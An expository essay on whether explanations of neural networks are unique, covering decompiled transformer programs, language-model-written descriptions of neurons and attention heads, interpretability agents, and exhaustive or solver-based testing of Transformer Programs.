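The full translation involves few choices, but at 16 million lines it is too long for anyone to read. Each step that shortens the program depends on a decision that could have been made differently.

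Two programs can both meet the 90% threshold by matching the network on 900 of 1,000 inputs, yet disagree with each other on 200 if they fail on different inputs. The threshold is stricter for tasks with long answers, because a single wrong token makes the whole answer count as a failure. If errors were independent, matching 90% of 100-token answers would require getting about 99.9% of the tokens right. Finding the most frequent letter requires only a single-token answer, so a program needs to get just 90% of the tokens right.

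A threshold of 95% would have changed the results for six of the 22 published programs, whose match was lower than that after pruning. The researchers would have had to report longer programs for these networks or count them as failures. Adding primitives can lower the match further, because that step has its own tolerance. Two published programs ended up below the original threshold, at 80% and 86%. The average over all the programs stayed at 95%.

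Varying the sparsity penalty λ shows how much choice of program remains for a single network. For 21 networks, the researchers compared all the pruning runs that reached a match of more than 90%. In 10 networks, every run led to the published program. In 17, every run gave a circuit that contained the published one or was contained in it. In the other four, at least one run gave a circuit for which neither was true. These circuits are rival explanations if a match above 90% is the only criterion. Choosing the shortest program would leave one explanation, but so would any other selection rule.

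Pruning can also hide redundancy. If two heads do the same job, the penalty favours removing one of them, and the program then describes a sufficient part of the network rather than everything it does. One could check for this by closing only the connections that the program uses. If the network still gave the right answers, it would have another way to produce them.

Training with different random seeds raises another question, because it produces different networks. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task, with the following results:

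| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated numbers | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
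| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

For the task of finding the most frequent letter, ten networks with seven different circuits all led to one program, because a program does not record which head or layer performs each computation. Anyone who considers location irrelevant can give these ten networks the same explanation. For copying lists without repeated pairs, seven networks led to four programs, so knowing the task and the architecture was not enough to predict the program.

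### Two ways to copy lists without repeated pairs

The clearest difference between programs comes from two stages of one training run. The network learned to copy lists in which a number can repeat but no pair of adjacent numbers does, such as 3, 7, 2, 7, 5. After writing 3 and 7, it has to write 2 next, not 5, although both follow a 7 in the list.

The program from the earlier stage adds two selections. One favours positions just after a 7, which hold the 2 and the 5. The other favours positions two places after a 3, which here means only the 2, so the 2 gets the highest total. The program from the later stage uses an MLP to combine the current number and the two before it into a single variable, with a separate entry for each of more than 4,000 possible triples. It then looks for an earlier triple that begins with the last two numbers written, here 3 and 7, and writes that triple's last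 number.

Both networks copied almost perfectly, and the final programs matched the earlier network on 99% of inputs and the later one on 91%. Huang and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that further training gave the MLP a larger role. That is plausible, but the later network may still contain the simpler mechanism, and pruning may have kept the one that relies more on the MLP. One could test this by closing every connection in the later network that the earlier program does not use and measuring the match.

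### Networks with a known program

Nobody knows the true program of a network that learned from data, so a good match cannot confirm that decompilation found it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) allows a more direct test by compiling RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers can compile a program, give the weights to a decompiler and compare the result with the original. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) generated random RASP programs and trained a model to recover the code from the compiled weights. Lindner and colleagues caution that compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones, so success on them does not show that a method works on ordinary transformers.

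Compiled networks can also show whether a test distinguishes algorithms that give the same answers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates. The researchers made 100 variants of each network, all at least 96% accurate, and compared their internal values. On a scale where 1 means two groups of networks are indistinguishable, pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while sorting programs paired with counting programs scored 0.01.

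The result of such a test can depend on which interventions it allows. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, compiled two programs that detect an a followed by a b. They agreed at all 98 positions in the 30 binary strings of up to four tokens. The compiler had used a pair of internal directions for an intermediate result, and Lžičař tested whether changes along a given pair could reproduce the effect of removing that one. The compiler's own pair did so almost perfectly, while the best of 500 random pairs left a relative error of 0.9% to 5.8%. When the test allowed any mixture of the two directions instead of a separate adjustment to each, it no longer identified the compiler's pair in three of four cases.

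In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), language models set the weights of networks that play the video game Breakout, without training them. Two of these models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra, then recovered programs from the weights that reproduced the networks' behavior, including their mistakes, in every game state tested. Some networks had units with weights so large that each was always either fully on or fully off, and the programs for these networks matched even on board states that cannot occur in a game. For networks with smaller weights, an exact translation into rules was possible only for states that can occur.

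## Python programs written to explain attention heads

The decompiled programs explain small transformers, each trained on a single task. A language model such as GPT-2 has many attention heads that process ordinary text, and researchers usually explain them one at a time. Increasingly, they have another language model write a description from examples of what a component does. The first descriptions were in English, and some are now executable programs.

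### Describing neurons in words

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* described all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. Each description's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations, and only about 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the descriptions capture correlations, not mechanisms, so even a high-scoring one could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

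*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly. It checked whether a neuron activates on all the texts that fit its description and no others, and whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles the concept described. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and intervening on their neurons had little or no effect.

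Nobody knows the correct description of a neuron in GPT-2, so a benchmark needs functions whose correct descriptions are known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 of them. Some are numerical formulas, some rearrange strings of letters, and some respond to a concept such as road transport. An agent (a language model that can run its own experiments) chooses inputs, observes the outputs and describes the function. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

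GPT-4's apparent success depended on the test. Its code for the string functions gave exactly the right outputs in 23% of cases, but its verbal descriptions of the same kind of function passed in 82%. In the verbal test, another language model used the description to pick the function's real behaviour from three options, and a vague description is often enough for that.

The test for numerical code can also be too lenient. One function in FIND drops from 9.7 to 0.7 near x = 5.7. GPT-4 ran it on the whole numbers from −50 to 50, then wrote a program in which the drop happens between −6 and 0. The program returns 0.7 at x = 5, although the function had returned 8.05 there in GPT-4's own run. A program passes FIND's test if its mean squared error is below 10% of the function's mean square between −128 and 128. This program would pass, at about 4%, because it is wrong on only about a twentieth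 of the range.

### From attention patterns to Python

Hayes and colleagues used Python programs instead of the verbal descriptions, since a program can replace part of the network while the network runs. They wrote one for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four models: BERT-base (144 heads), GPT-2 small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model (672). Each position can read from the whole text in BERT, but only from itself and earlier positions in the other three models.

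The procedure for each head has five steps:

1. Run the model on short, simple stories and record how much the head reads from each position at every other position.
2. Keep the largest 2.5% of these attention weights and list them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for Python functions that take the text and return the full table of attention weights. The functions can use standard libraries for arithmetic and grammar.
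4. Run the candidates and rank them by Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.
5. Show Claude the texts on which the top candidate did best and worst, together with the real attention, and ask for one revision. Keep whichever version fits better on stories held back for this purpose.

The whole project used fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, between two and three per head, and cost about $150. By comparison, the exhaustive search for a law of galaxies scored 22.4 million formulas. The search for programs was therefore far too small to show that a head has no other good explanation.

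For the final evaluation, Hayes and colleagues used a different measure, intersection over union, which we can call the overlap score. If A_ij is the head's attention from position i to position j, and Â_ij is the program's, then

overlap = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)

The score is 1 if the two tables are identical and 0 if they never put attention in the same place.

The paper describes the scores differently in different places. The main results give means of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, using the best program found for each head. In an appendix, Hayes and colleagues call Llama's scores generally moderate compared with the close matches in GPT-2, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's higher mean. In the discussion, they mention scores of up to 99%, which can only refer to individual heads. They also say that a substantial fraction of heads score below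 40%, and that BERT's heads are the hardest to fit.

### Three programs with the same score

Suppose that a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token of the text and 0.1 on the most recent noun. The table compares it with three programs, at a position where the previous token is not that noun:

| | First token | Last noun | Previous token | Overlap | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
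| The head | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | | |
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.036 |
| Program B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.069 |
| Program C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

Program A always reads the first token. Its smaller values add up to 0.9 and its larger ones to 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so its overlap is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. Program B reads the previous token instead of the noun. Its smaller values also add up to 0.9 and its larger ones to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so its overlap is the same. Program C reads from the right places in the wrong proportions, and its overlap is also 0.82.

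If the weights at each position add up to 1 and the program puts a share d of its attention in the wrong place, the overlap is always (1 − d)/(1 + d). The overlap therefore depends only on how much attention is misplaced, not on where it goes. An overlap of 0.69 means that about 18% is misplaced, and an overlap of 0.4 means about 43%.

The Jensen–Shannon measure does separate the three programs, and it correctly gives C the lowest, and therefore best, score. But it can rank only the programs that Claude writes, and Claude's prompt may omit the noun. In a text of 40 tokens, the table of attention weights has 1,600 entries, so the largest 2.5% are 40 entries. For this head, those are the 40 weights on the first token, which leaves no room in the prompt for the noun. A longer text would leave room for it.

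Averaging over many positions can raise a wrong program's score above the right one's. Suppose the previous token is the last noun at one position in five. Program B matches the head exactly at those positions, so it misplaces only 8% of its attention overall and its score rises to 0.92/1.08 = 0.85. Program C, which has the right rule, stays at 0.82.

Real heads often behave like the one in this example. Hayes and colleagues had a language model sort the programs into six broad categories. Programs that mostly read the first token fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads well, but the researchers warn that heads in this category may differ significantly in what they do with other tokens. They also report that many Llama heads mostly read the first token but occasionally do something else.

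A simple remedy is to ignore the special token at the start of the text and rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again, as Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) do in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. If we do the same with the first token here, the head puts all its remaining attention on the noun. Program C then scores 1, program B scores 0 wherever the previous token is not the noun, and program A has no attention left to compare.

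### Programs written for other heads

After writing a program for every head, Hayes and colleagues scored each head against all the programs for the same model. In many cases, a program written for a different head fitted better than the head's own. This should have been rare if each program had captured a rule specific to its own head.

The comparison is harsh, because a head's own program has to score higher than at least 143 others and may fall short by a tiny margin. Many of the programs are also variations on reading the first token, so the top-scoring program may differ from the head's own only in details. Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to describe several heads, which is reasonable if the aim is a small library of common attention patterns.

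Cases where another head's program wins are harder to reconcile with the idea that each program explains its head. Claude wrote the winning program to fit different data, and the researchers then chose it for its score. When many programs score close to the winner, the head has a large Rashomon set, and having the highest score gives little evidence of which rule the head follows. Reporting how many programs score within, say, 0.02 of the best would show how often heads have such large sets.

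### Replacing heads in the running model

A program might resemble a head's attention but miss the part that affects the model's output. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the models with the attention weights of some heads replaced by the programs' output. They chose heads in order of overlap score, starting with the highest.

They measured the damage on the same kind of stories by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among. Replacing 25% of the heads with the programs raised perplexity by 16%, for example from 10 to 11.6. In TinyLlama, replacing only 5% of the heads with a simple positional pattern instead raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. On six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads with the programs without a significant loss of accuracy.

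Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. But replacing a head can also do little damage because the head was doing nothing important. Hayes and colleagues mention that earlier researchers found they could remove many heads. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the damage from deleting the head with the damage from substituting the program. The positional pattern can't replace deletion as a baseline, because it can make a head copy from the wrong places and do more harm than removing the head.

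The example above suggests how a wrong program could pass the replacement test. A head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors it copies. Suppose that the vector it copies from the first token is close to zero, so that only the noun has any effect. The three programs then do very different things:

- Program A copies almost nothing, which amounts to deleting the head.
- Program B copies information from the wrong word.
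- Program C copies the right information at twice the strength.

If the noun hardly matters to the model's predictions, all three will pass a replacement test, and so will deletion.

The same problem affects the correlation that Hayes and colleagues found between a program's overlap score and how little damage it does, which was above 0.9 in every model. The programs' accuracy may explain part of it. But heads that mostly read the first token are easy to fit and may also be unimportant, which would produce a correlation even if the programs missed everything else these heads do. Comparing several programs for one head would separate the two effects.

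The programs did far less damage than the positional pattern. The attention pattern must therefore matter for some heads, and an arbitrary program is not enough.

But a pattern that ruins TinyLlama's predictions after replacing 5% of the heads is a weak baseline. A harder and more informative test would compare the chosen program with one that has the same overlap score but follows a different rule, as with B and C.

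A useful summary for each head would be the share of the loss increase from deleting the head that is prevented by replacing it with the program instead. If deleting a head raises the loss by 0.10 and replacing it with the program raises the loss by 0.02, the program recovers 80% of what the head contributes. If both raise the loss by 0.001, the program recovers nothing, however high its overlap score. Averages over many heads hide such failures, because a few important and well-explained heads can offset many whose programs recover nothing.

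Hayes and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They say that many high-scoring programs are not very complex, and that some models answered questions slightly better after a few replacements, possibly because this removed unneeded heads.

### What the programs leave out

A program with a perfect overlap score would still explain only where a head reads, because the head's original matrices do the copying, even during the replacement test. Two heads that both read the last noun can therefore share a program even if one copies the noun's meaning and the other copies whether it is singular or plural.

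Other methods directly describe what a head writes. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the work that followed OpenAI's neuron descriptions, covers one called MAPS, which turns a head's weights into a table that links each token in the vocabulary to other tokens. If the entries for countries point to their capitals, for example, the head probably maps countries to capitals. A program for where a head reads and a table for what it writes would together cover much more of its behaviour than either alone.

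The programs also do not explain how a head computes its attention pattern. A program receives the text, while a head receives vectors that earlier layers have processed. A program that calls a library function to find the last noun does not explain how the network recognises nouns, which may be the harder part of the task. The grammar tools often rely on trained statistical models, so a short program can contain another opaque model.

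Another mismatch in GPT-2 and the Llama models is that a program can pass the complete sentence to a grammar tool, while a head can use only the words up to its current position. In "They saw her duck under the table", the last three words show that "duck" is a verb. The head has no access to those words when it processes "duck", so a program that relies on the tool's answer cannot be computing the pattern in the same way as the network.

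Changing the data could reveal such differences. Hayes and colleagues wrote the programs from simple stories and measured their overlap on other stories from the same collection. The multiple-choice questions use other kinds of text, but they measure only the whole model's accuracy, which may not depend on the heads in question. Measuring the overlap on computer code or legal documents would show directly whether each rule still holds.

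### Agents that run their own experiments

Claude saw a fixed set of examples and one round of corrections. Newer systems let the language model design experiments, including interventions inside the network, which can distinguish between explanations that fit the same attention patterns.

Haklay and colleagues built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that researchers had already explained. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, wrote new prompts to test them and repeated the process, using about 14 experiments on average. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but a single request to the same model, with the results of a standard set of experiments attached, did about as well.

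Some disagreements exposed weaknesses in the published explanations. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in a small Pythia model a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A program that always reads the previous token would often be wrong about this head, even though it expresses the accepted explanation exactly.

Agreement with published work is also weak evidence because the agent may remember that work. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one well-known circuit in GPT-2, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. Scrambling the experimental results lowered its accuracy only when the scrambling was severe. This problem affects Hayes and colleagues less because they score each program against real attention weights, which a remembered explanation would still have to fit.

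Instead of relying on published answers, Haklay and colleagues propose swapping parts of two heads that supposedly do the same job. They swap the matrices that determine where the heads read, then separately those that determine what they copy, and measure how much the model's predictions change. This would be a good test of a program library, because if two heads share a program, the first swap should barely change the predictions. The second swap would show whether the heads also copy the same information.

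*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an agent on components with known explanations. The 163 components come from 84 small transformers that other researchers had built to follow particular RASP programs. The agent observes a component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another.

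Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at labelling components, choosing the right label out of five for 79% of them, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at describing the overall task, which it did correctly for 83% of the circuits, but its descriptions of individual components scored only 0.59 out of 1. An agent can therefore work out what a circuit does and still be wrong about how its parts do it, which is to be expected when several mechanisms produce the same behaviour.

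Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but failed when testing them. Some planned incomplete tests, and others wrote code that did not run. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of attempts to run code succeeded. Identifiability depends on testing, because a hypothesis that fits the observations may have alternatives that only a well-designed intervention can rule out. The tasks are too different from those in FIND to measure progress since 2023.

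Language models can now also read some explanations directly from the weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models trained on English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters, and asked it to find the heads that copy earlier text and name the language of the training data. The task resembles decompilation, because the products of a head's matrices show where it tends to read and what it writes. An earlier study by other researchers put the same questions to GPT-6 Astra, which listed exactly the right copying heads in all three of that study's networks. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reports that even a model small enough for a laptop can do some of this work.

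In all 15 of Kundu's runs, Claude's list of copying heads included the one that measurements had identified. Claude also named English as the training language in all 15 runs, although two of the three networks were trained on something else. If Kundu had tested only the English network, all of Claude's answers about the language would have been correct. Astra had named the language correctly in all six of its attempts.

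## A program that passed every sampled test and was wrong

The programs that Claude wrote for attention heads only approximate those heads, so one can always ask what they miss. That doubt mostly disappears if the network itself converts into code. Friedman, Wettig and Chen designed networks of this kind, which they call Transformer Programs, in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). The Discrete Transformer took over their idea of storing each result as a separate named variable, but it needs symbolic regression to guess what its arithmetic blocks compute. In a Transformer Program, every part has a form that translates directly into Python:

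- **Categorical heads** use a table that pairs each value of one variable with a value of another. The head finds the closest position with a match and copies a value from it.
- **Numerical heads** use the same kind of table but add up a number over all matching positions, so they can count.
- **MLPs** are lookup tables that read a few variables and return one of a fixed set of values.
- **The classifier** scores each possible answer by adding up learned weights for the variables, and returns the answer with the highest score.

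These programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of the seven small tasks in the original tests, but they are not always easy to read. One program for sorting short lists had about 300 lines and relied on rules of thumb, such as raising the score of 1 in the first two places if the list contains a 1.

People who use such a program usually rely on a summary, such as "it sorts" or "it counts". That summary is also an explanation, and Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* that a perfect test score is weak evidence for it.

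### Seven copies of 4

One task, histogram, is to replace each number in a list with the number of times it occurs. For [1, 5, 1, 2], the answer is [2, 1, 2, 1]. The lists contain one to seven numbers, each from 0 to 5. One trained program got every list in a random test set right, but for a list of seven 4s, it returned seven 6s instead of seven 7s.

The relevant part of its code does the following:

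1. At a position that holds a 4, select every position that holds a 4.
2. Add 1 for each selected position, which gives 7.
3. Score the answer labels and return the one with the highest score.

The program reads the labels from the header of its weight file, which lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it cannot output seven even when it counts to seven correctly. The labels came from the answers in the training data, and no training list had seven as an answer. This is unsurprising because only one in 46,656 random lists of seven numbers repeats a single number throughout, and the standard training set had at most 20,000 lists of all lengths.

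Both "it returns the count" and "it returns the count, but never more than six" therefore fit the whole test set, but the simpler summary is wrong.

### Running all 335,922 lists

There are 6 + 6² + … + 6⁷ = 335,922 possible lists, few enough to run every one. Lee and colleagues ran them all on a second network with the same architecture but a different random seed. The network failed on 42 lists. The failures were all 6 lists of seven equal numbers and 36 of the 216 lists in which some number occurs exactly six times. This network did have a label for six, so a missing label cannot explain the 36 failures. Lists with six equal numbers are rare, so training probably included too few of them to set the weights for that label well.

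Random testing can easily miss so few failures. If we draw 10,000 lists, each equally likely, the chance of missing all 42 is

(1 − 42/335,922)^10,000 ≈ 0.29

The network would therefore get a perfect score on about 29% of such tests. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) gives the general formula: a program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs has a (1 − ε)^m chance of passing a test of m random inputs. Reducing the network's chance of a perfect score to 1% would take a test of about 37,000 lists. A program that failed only on the six lists of seven equal numbers would pass a test of 10,000 lists 84% of the time.

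Lee and colleagues then retrained the network on data with more large counts. They built 45% of the training lists to contain a large count, and most of those lists repeated a single number throughout. Five networks trained this way with different seeds answered all 335,922 lists correctly. This check guarantees correct answers, as the accuracy proofs for permutation networks do, but it doesn't rely on any explanation.

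One of the retrained programs also shows how easy it is to misread a correct answer. For seven 4s, it gives the answers 6 and 7 these scores at the first position:

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| The sum of the counts, 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The count of seven favours the answer 6, but the program returns 7 because another head adds up the counts at all seven positions to get 49, which strongly favours 7. Someone who saw the program count to seven and then return 7 would naturally, but wrongly, explain the answer by the count.

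Adding difficult examples was much less reliable for sorting. One sorting program with a perfect test score turned a list of six 3s into [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. Five networks trained on ordinary data failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible lists, and training on more lists with many repeats raised the average to 48. Only one of about 30 networks retrained with various mixtures of examples passed the exhaustive check.

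### Partly right answers

Earlier studies of Transformer Programs reported token accuracy, the share of individual output tokens that are right. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right. The table gives results for the best of 240 networks on each task:

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Checking two kinds of brackets | 99.35% | 95.75% |
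| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

A later addition program, for example, gave 31 instead of 41 as the sum of 19 and 22, so it got one of the two digits right. When the addition task includes hints, the program has to write a letter before each digit. The letters always come in alphabetical order, so a program can get many tokens right without adding the numbers.

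The code describes the network exactly only after annealing, which turns weighted mixtures of variables into single choices, as in the Discrete Transformer. One addition network that still used mixtures got 90.50% of whole answers right. The program extracted from the same saved weights got 14.16% right, even though it was scored without the filler tokens that counted in the network's score.

Extraction keeps only the strongest option in each mixture, but the later parts of the network had learned to work with the full mixtures. This program would be a badly wrong explanation of the network that scored 90.50%. The network also lost its high score with further training, ending at 56.12%. On another task, five networks all exceeded 99.8% while they used mixtures, but their final scores ranged from 32% to 100%.

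### Searching for a distinguishing input

To look for errors without testing every list, Lee and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. They translated the network's operations and the task definition into such conditions, then used the solver to search for inputs that produced a wrong answer. They ran the extracted Python code on each input the solver found to confirm the error.

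This method requires a definition of the right answer, which nobody has for most components of a language model. A technique from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs, needs only two candidate programs and a way to run the system they are meant to describe. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, used it to build short programs without loops, and to work out what deliberately obscured code, such as malware, computes. The lecture slides by Samanta, *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, set out the procedure:

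1. Find a program that fits all the examples so far. The solver can do this because numbers describe each program: the line on which each operation stands, and the lines from which it takes its inputs.
2. Ask the solver for a second program that also fits, together with a distinguishing input for the two programs.
3. Run the system on that input and add the result to the examples. At least one of the two programs no longer fits, so discard it.
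4. Repeat until no second program exists, then check the remaining one by other means.

Suppose two candidates fit every example so far in the case of the histogram program that failed on seven 4s. For a number that occurs c times, candidate A returns c, and candidate B returns c or 6, whichever is smaller. The solver searches for a list of at most seven numbers that gives different outputs for A and B. The outputs differ only if c is greater than 6, so the list must be the same number repeated seven times.

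Suppose the solver returns a list of seven 4s. A predicts seven 7s and B predicts seven 6s. We run the histogram program, get seven 6s, and discard A. Only about one random list in 56,000 would have distinguished A from B.

B has survived one round but may still be wrong. If we were describing the network with 42 failures, B would also give the wrong output on the 36 lists with a count of six. The search would test the network on one of those lists only if the hypothesis language contained a program that differs from B there. Otherwise it would return B as the only remaining candidate. This is why the procedure ends with a separate check.

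*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) extends the method by computing a condition under which two programs must differ, instead of a single input. For A and B, this could be "some number occurs more than six times". A person can learn much more from this condition than from one list.

Chan and Cotterell have a language model propose ordinary Python programs, and they choose each input to reveal as much as possible about which program is right. If the model assigns the right program a probability of one in a thousand, and each result rules out at least half of the remaining probability, their procedure stops after at most nine inputs. On a benchmark of Python programs, the procedure improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model agent working without it.

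Python is too rich for a solver to compare any two programs on all inputs, so Chan and Cotterell compare programs on a random sample and treat those that agree on the whole sample as equivalent. This brings back the original problem, because with a sample of 10,000 lists, A and B would count as the same program 84% of the time. They also prove that the procedure returns a wrong program that fits every answer if that program started out more probable than the right one. A language model would probably assign a higher probability to "returns the count" than to "returns the count, but never more than six", so the choice of questions matters a great deal.

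### Longer inputs, slow solvers and equal functions

An exhaustive check does not cover inputs outside its domain. The retrained histogram program whose scores appear above has labels only up to seven, so it could not give the right answer for eight 4s.

For some simple languages, a search can cover inputs of every length. Jiang and colleagues started from a known program in C-RASP, the counting dialect of RASP, and searched for a shorter equivalent. After each attempt, a model checker either proved that the two programs agree on all inputs or returned an input on which they differ, which guided the next attempt. The search succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks within a 300-second limit, after 4 to 27 rounds. However, the checker only compares C-RASP programs, so it cannot check whether a program matches a trained transformer.

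Solvers can also be slow. According to *Syntia*, a paper on analysing obscured code, finding distinguishing inputs is the most computationally demanding step of the method. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, proved that the underlying problem is NP-hard for many such methods even when the number of candidate programs is finite, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Lee and colleagues used a solver on a task called double histogram, which involves counting how many different numbers occur equally often. The solver took about 100 minutes to check lists of six numbers and had not finished lists of seven after eight hours. They ran all 279,936 lists of seven directly instead.

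Even a faster solver could not distinguish programs that compute the same function in different ways. Jha and Seshia define the target of a search as a set of behaviours, regardless of how a program produces them. The two programs that compute the AND of three bits in different orders have the same behaviour, so no distinguishing input exists and the search stops. Similarly, Lee and colleagues could not have learned from lists and answers alone that the retrained histogram program's answer 7 depends on the sum 49. They learned this from the scores inside the program.

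### Readable code without a known algorithm

They also traced two programs for frequency ranking, which lists the different numbers in order from most to least common. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the right answer is [4, 3, 1], but the first program returned [4, 4, 1]. In the second place, it used a correct count of the 4s in a way that favoured the wrong answer:

| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
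|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| The count of 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The second program came from a larger training set with more ties. It returned [4, 1, 1] because a correct count, this time of the 3s, again lowered the score of the right answer.

These traces explain only two particular mistakes. They do not show what the programs would do without those counts, because later parts of the code may use them again. The programs have 2,145 and 2,022 lines, and each contains 96 heads and lookup tables that feed into one another. Lee and colleagues could read every line, but they did not recover the full ranking algorithm of either program. They had also written a program by hand that does the task correctly for lists up to a fixed length. It counts each number, records where it first occurs and looks up the answer in a table. It needs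 only two layers, whereas the trained programs had four and still made mistakes.

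## What each use of an explanation requires

Someone who only wants to know what a ranking program returns can run it without knowing its algorithm, but someone who wants to repair it needs to know more. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, and in particular about whether an explanation has to be the only one that fits.

### Three views on uniqueness

Pragmatists hold that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues connect this view with the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a version of it in 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that the team has given up complete reverse-engineering as a goal and now measures progress by "proxy tasks", on which success would be evidence of progress towards a safety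 goal. They say the field's useful results so far came from a very incomplete understanding of models.

Others want to know the mechanism that the network actually uses. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that Elhage and colleagues hoped reverse-engineering transformers might even help people anticipate safety problems in models that did not exist yet. Accurate predictions on today's inputs would not achieve that. Leo Gao has defended this ambition because he thinks deeper understanding is more likely to carry over when models change. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if task scores determine which research continues, methods that raise scores will crowd out methods that produce understanding.

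A middle view requires an explanation to be unique only up to a stated class of equivalent explanations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They write that causal abstraction can show only that a given set of interventions does not distinguish a program from a network, not that the two have the same structure. They also expect complex models to have several fully correct abstractions.

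Explanatory pluralism, a view from the philosophy of science, seems to give the pragmatists only partial support. Pluralists argue that the world is too complex for any single explanation, so several can coexist because they answer different questions or simplify in different ways. A diagram of logic gates and a one-line summary of the same network can coexist like this. But pluralism doesn't help when two explanations answer the same question at the same level of detail and assign NAND and NOR to opposite neurons.

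The other idea is contrastive underdetermination, in which the evidence supports incompatible theories equally well. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results. That physicists accept both supports the middle view better than it supports tolerating every rival explanation of a network. In ordinary cases a standard transformation converts one formulation into the other, so the pair resembles two logical formulas that differ only in their labels. The two programs that compute the AND of three bits in different orders differ in more than labels, because they predict different results when an experimenter swaps an internal value.

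### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prompted the reply by Wu and colleagues. They argued that an intervention can change a network's output as predicted without revealing how the network normally works. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

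The unit h₁ is disconnected because nothing uses its output. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input, but changing it would affect the output. Only h₃ carries the signal.

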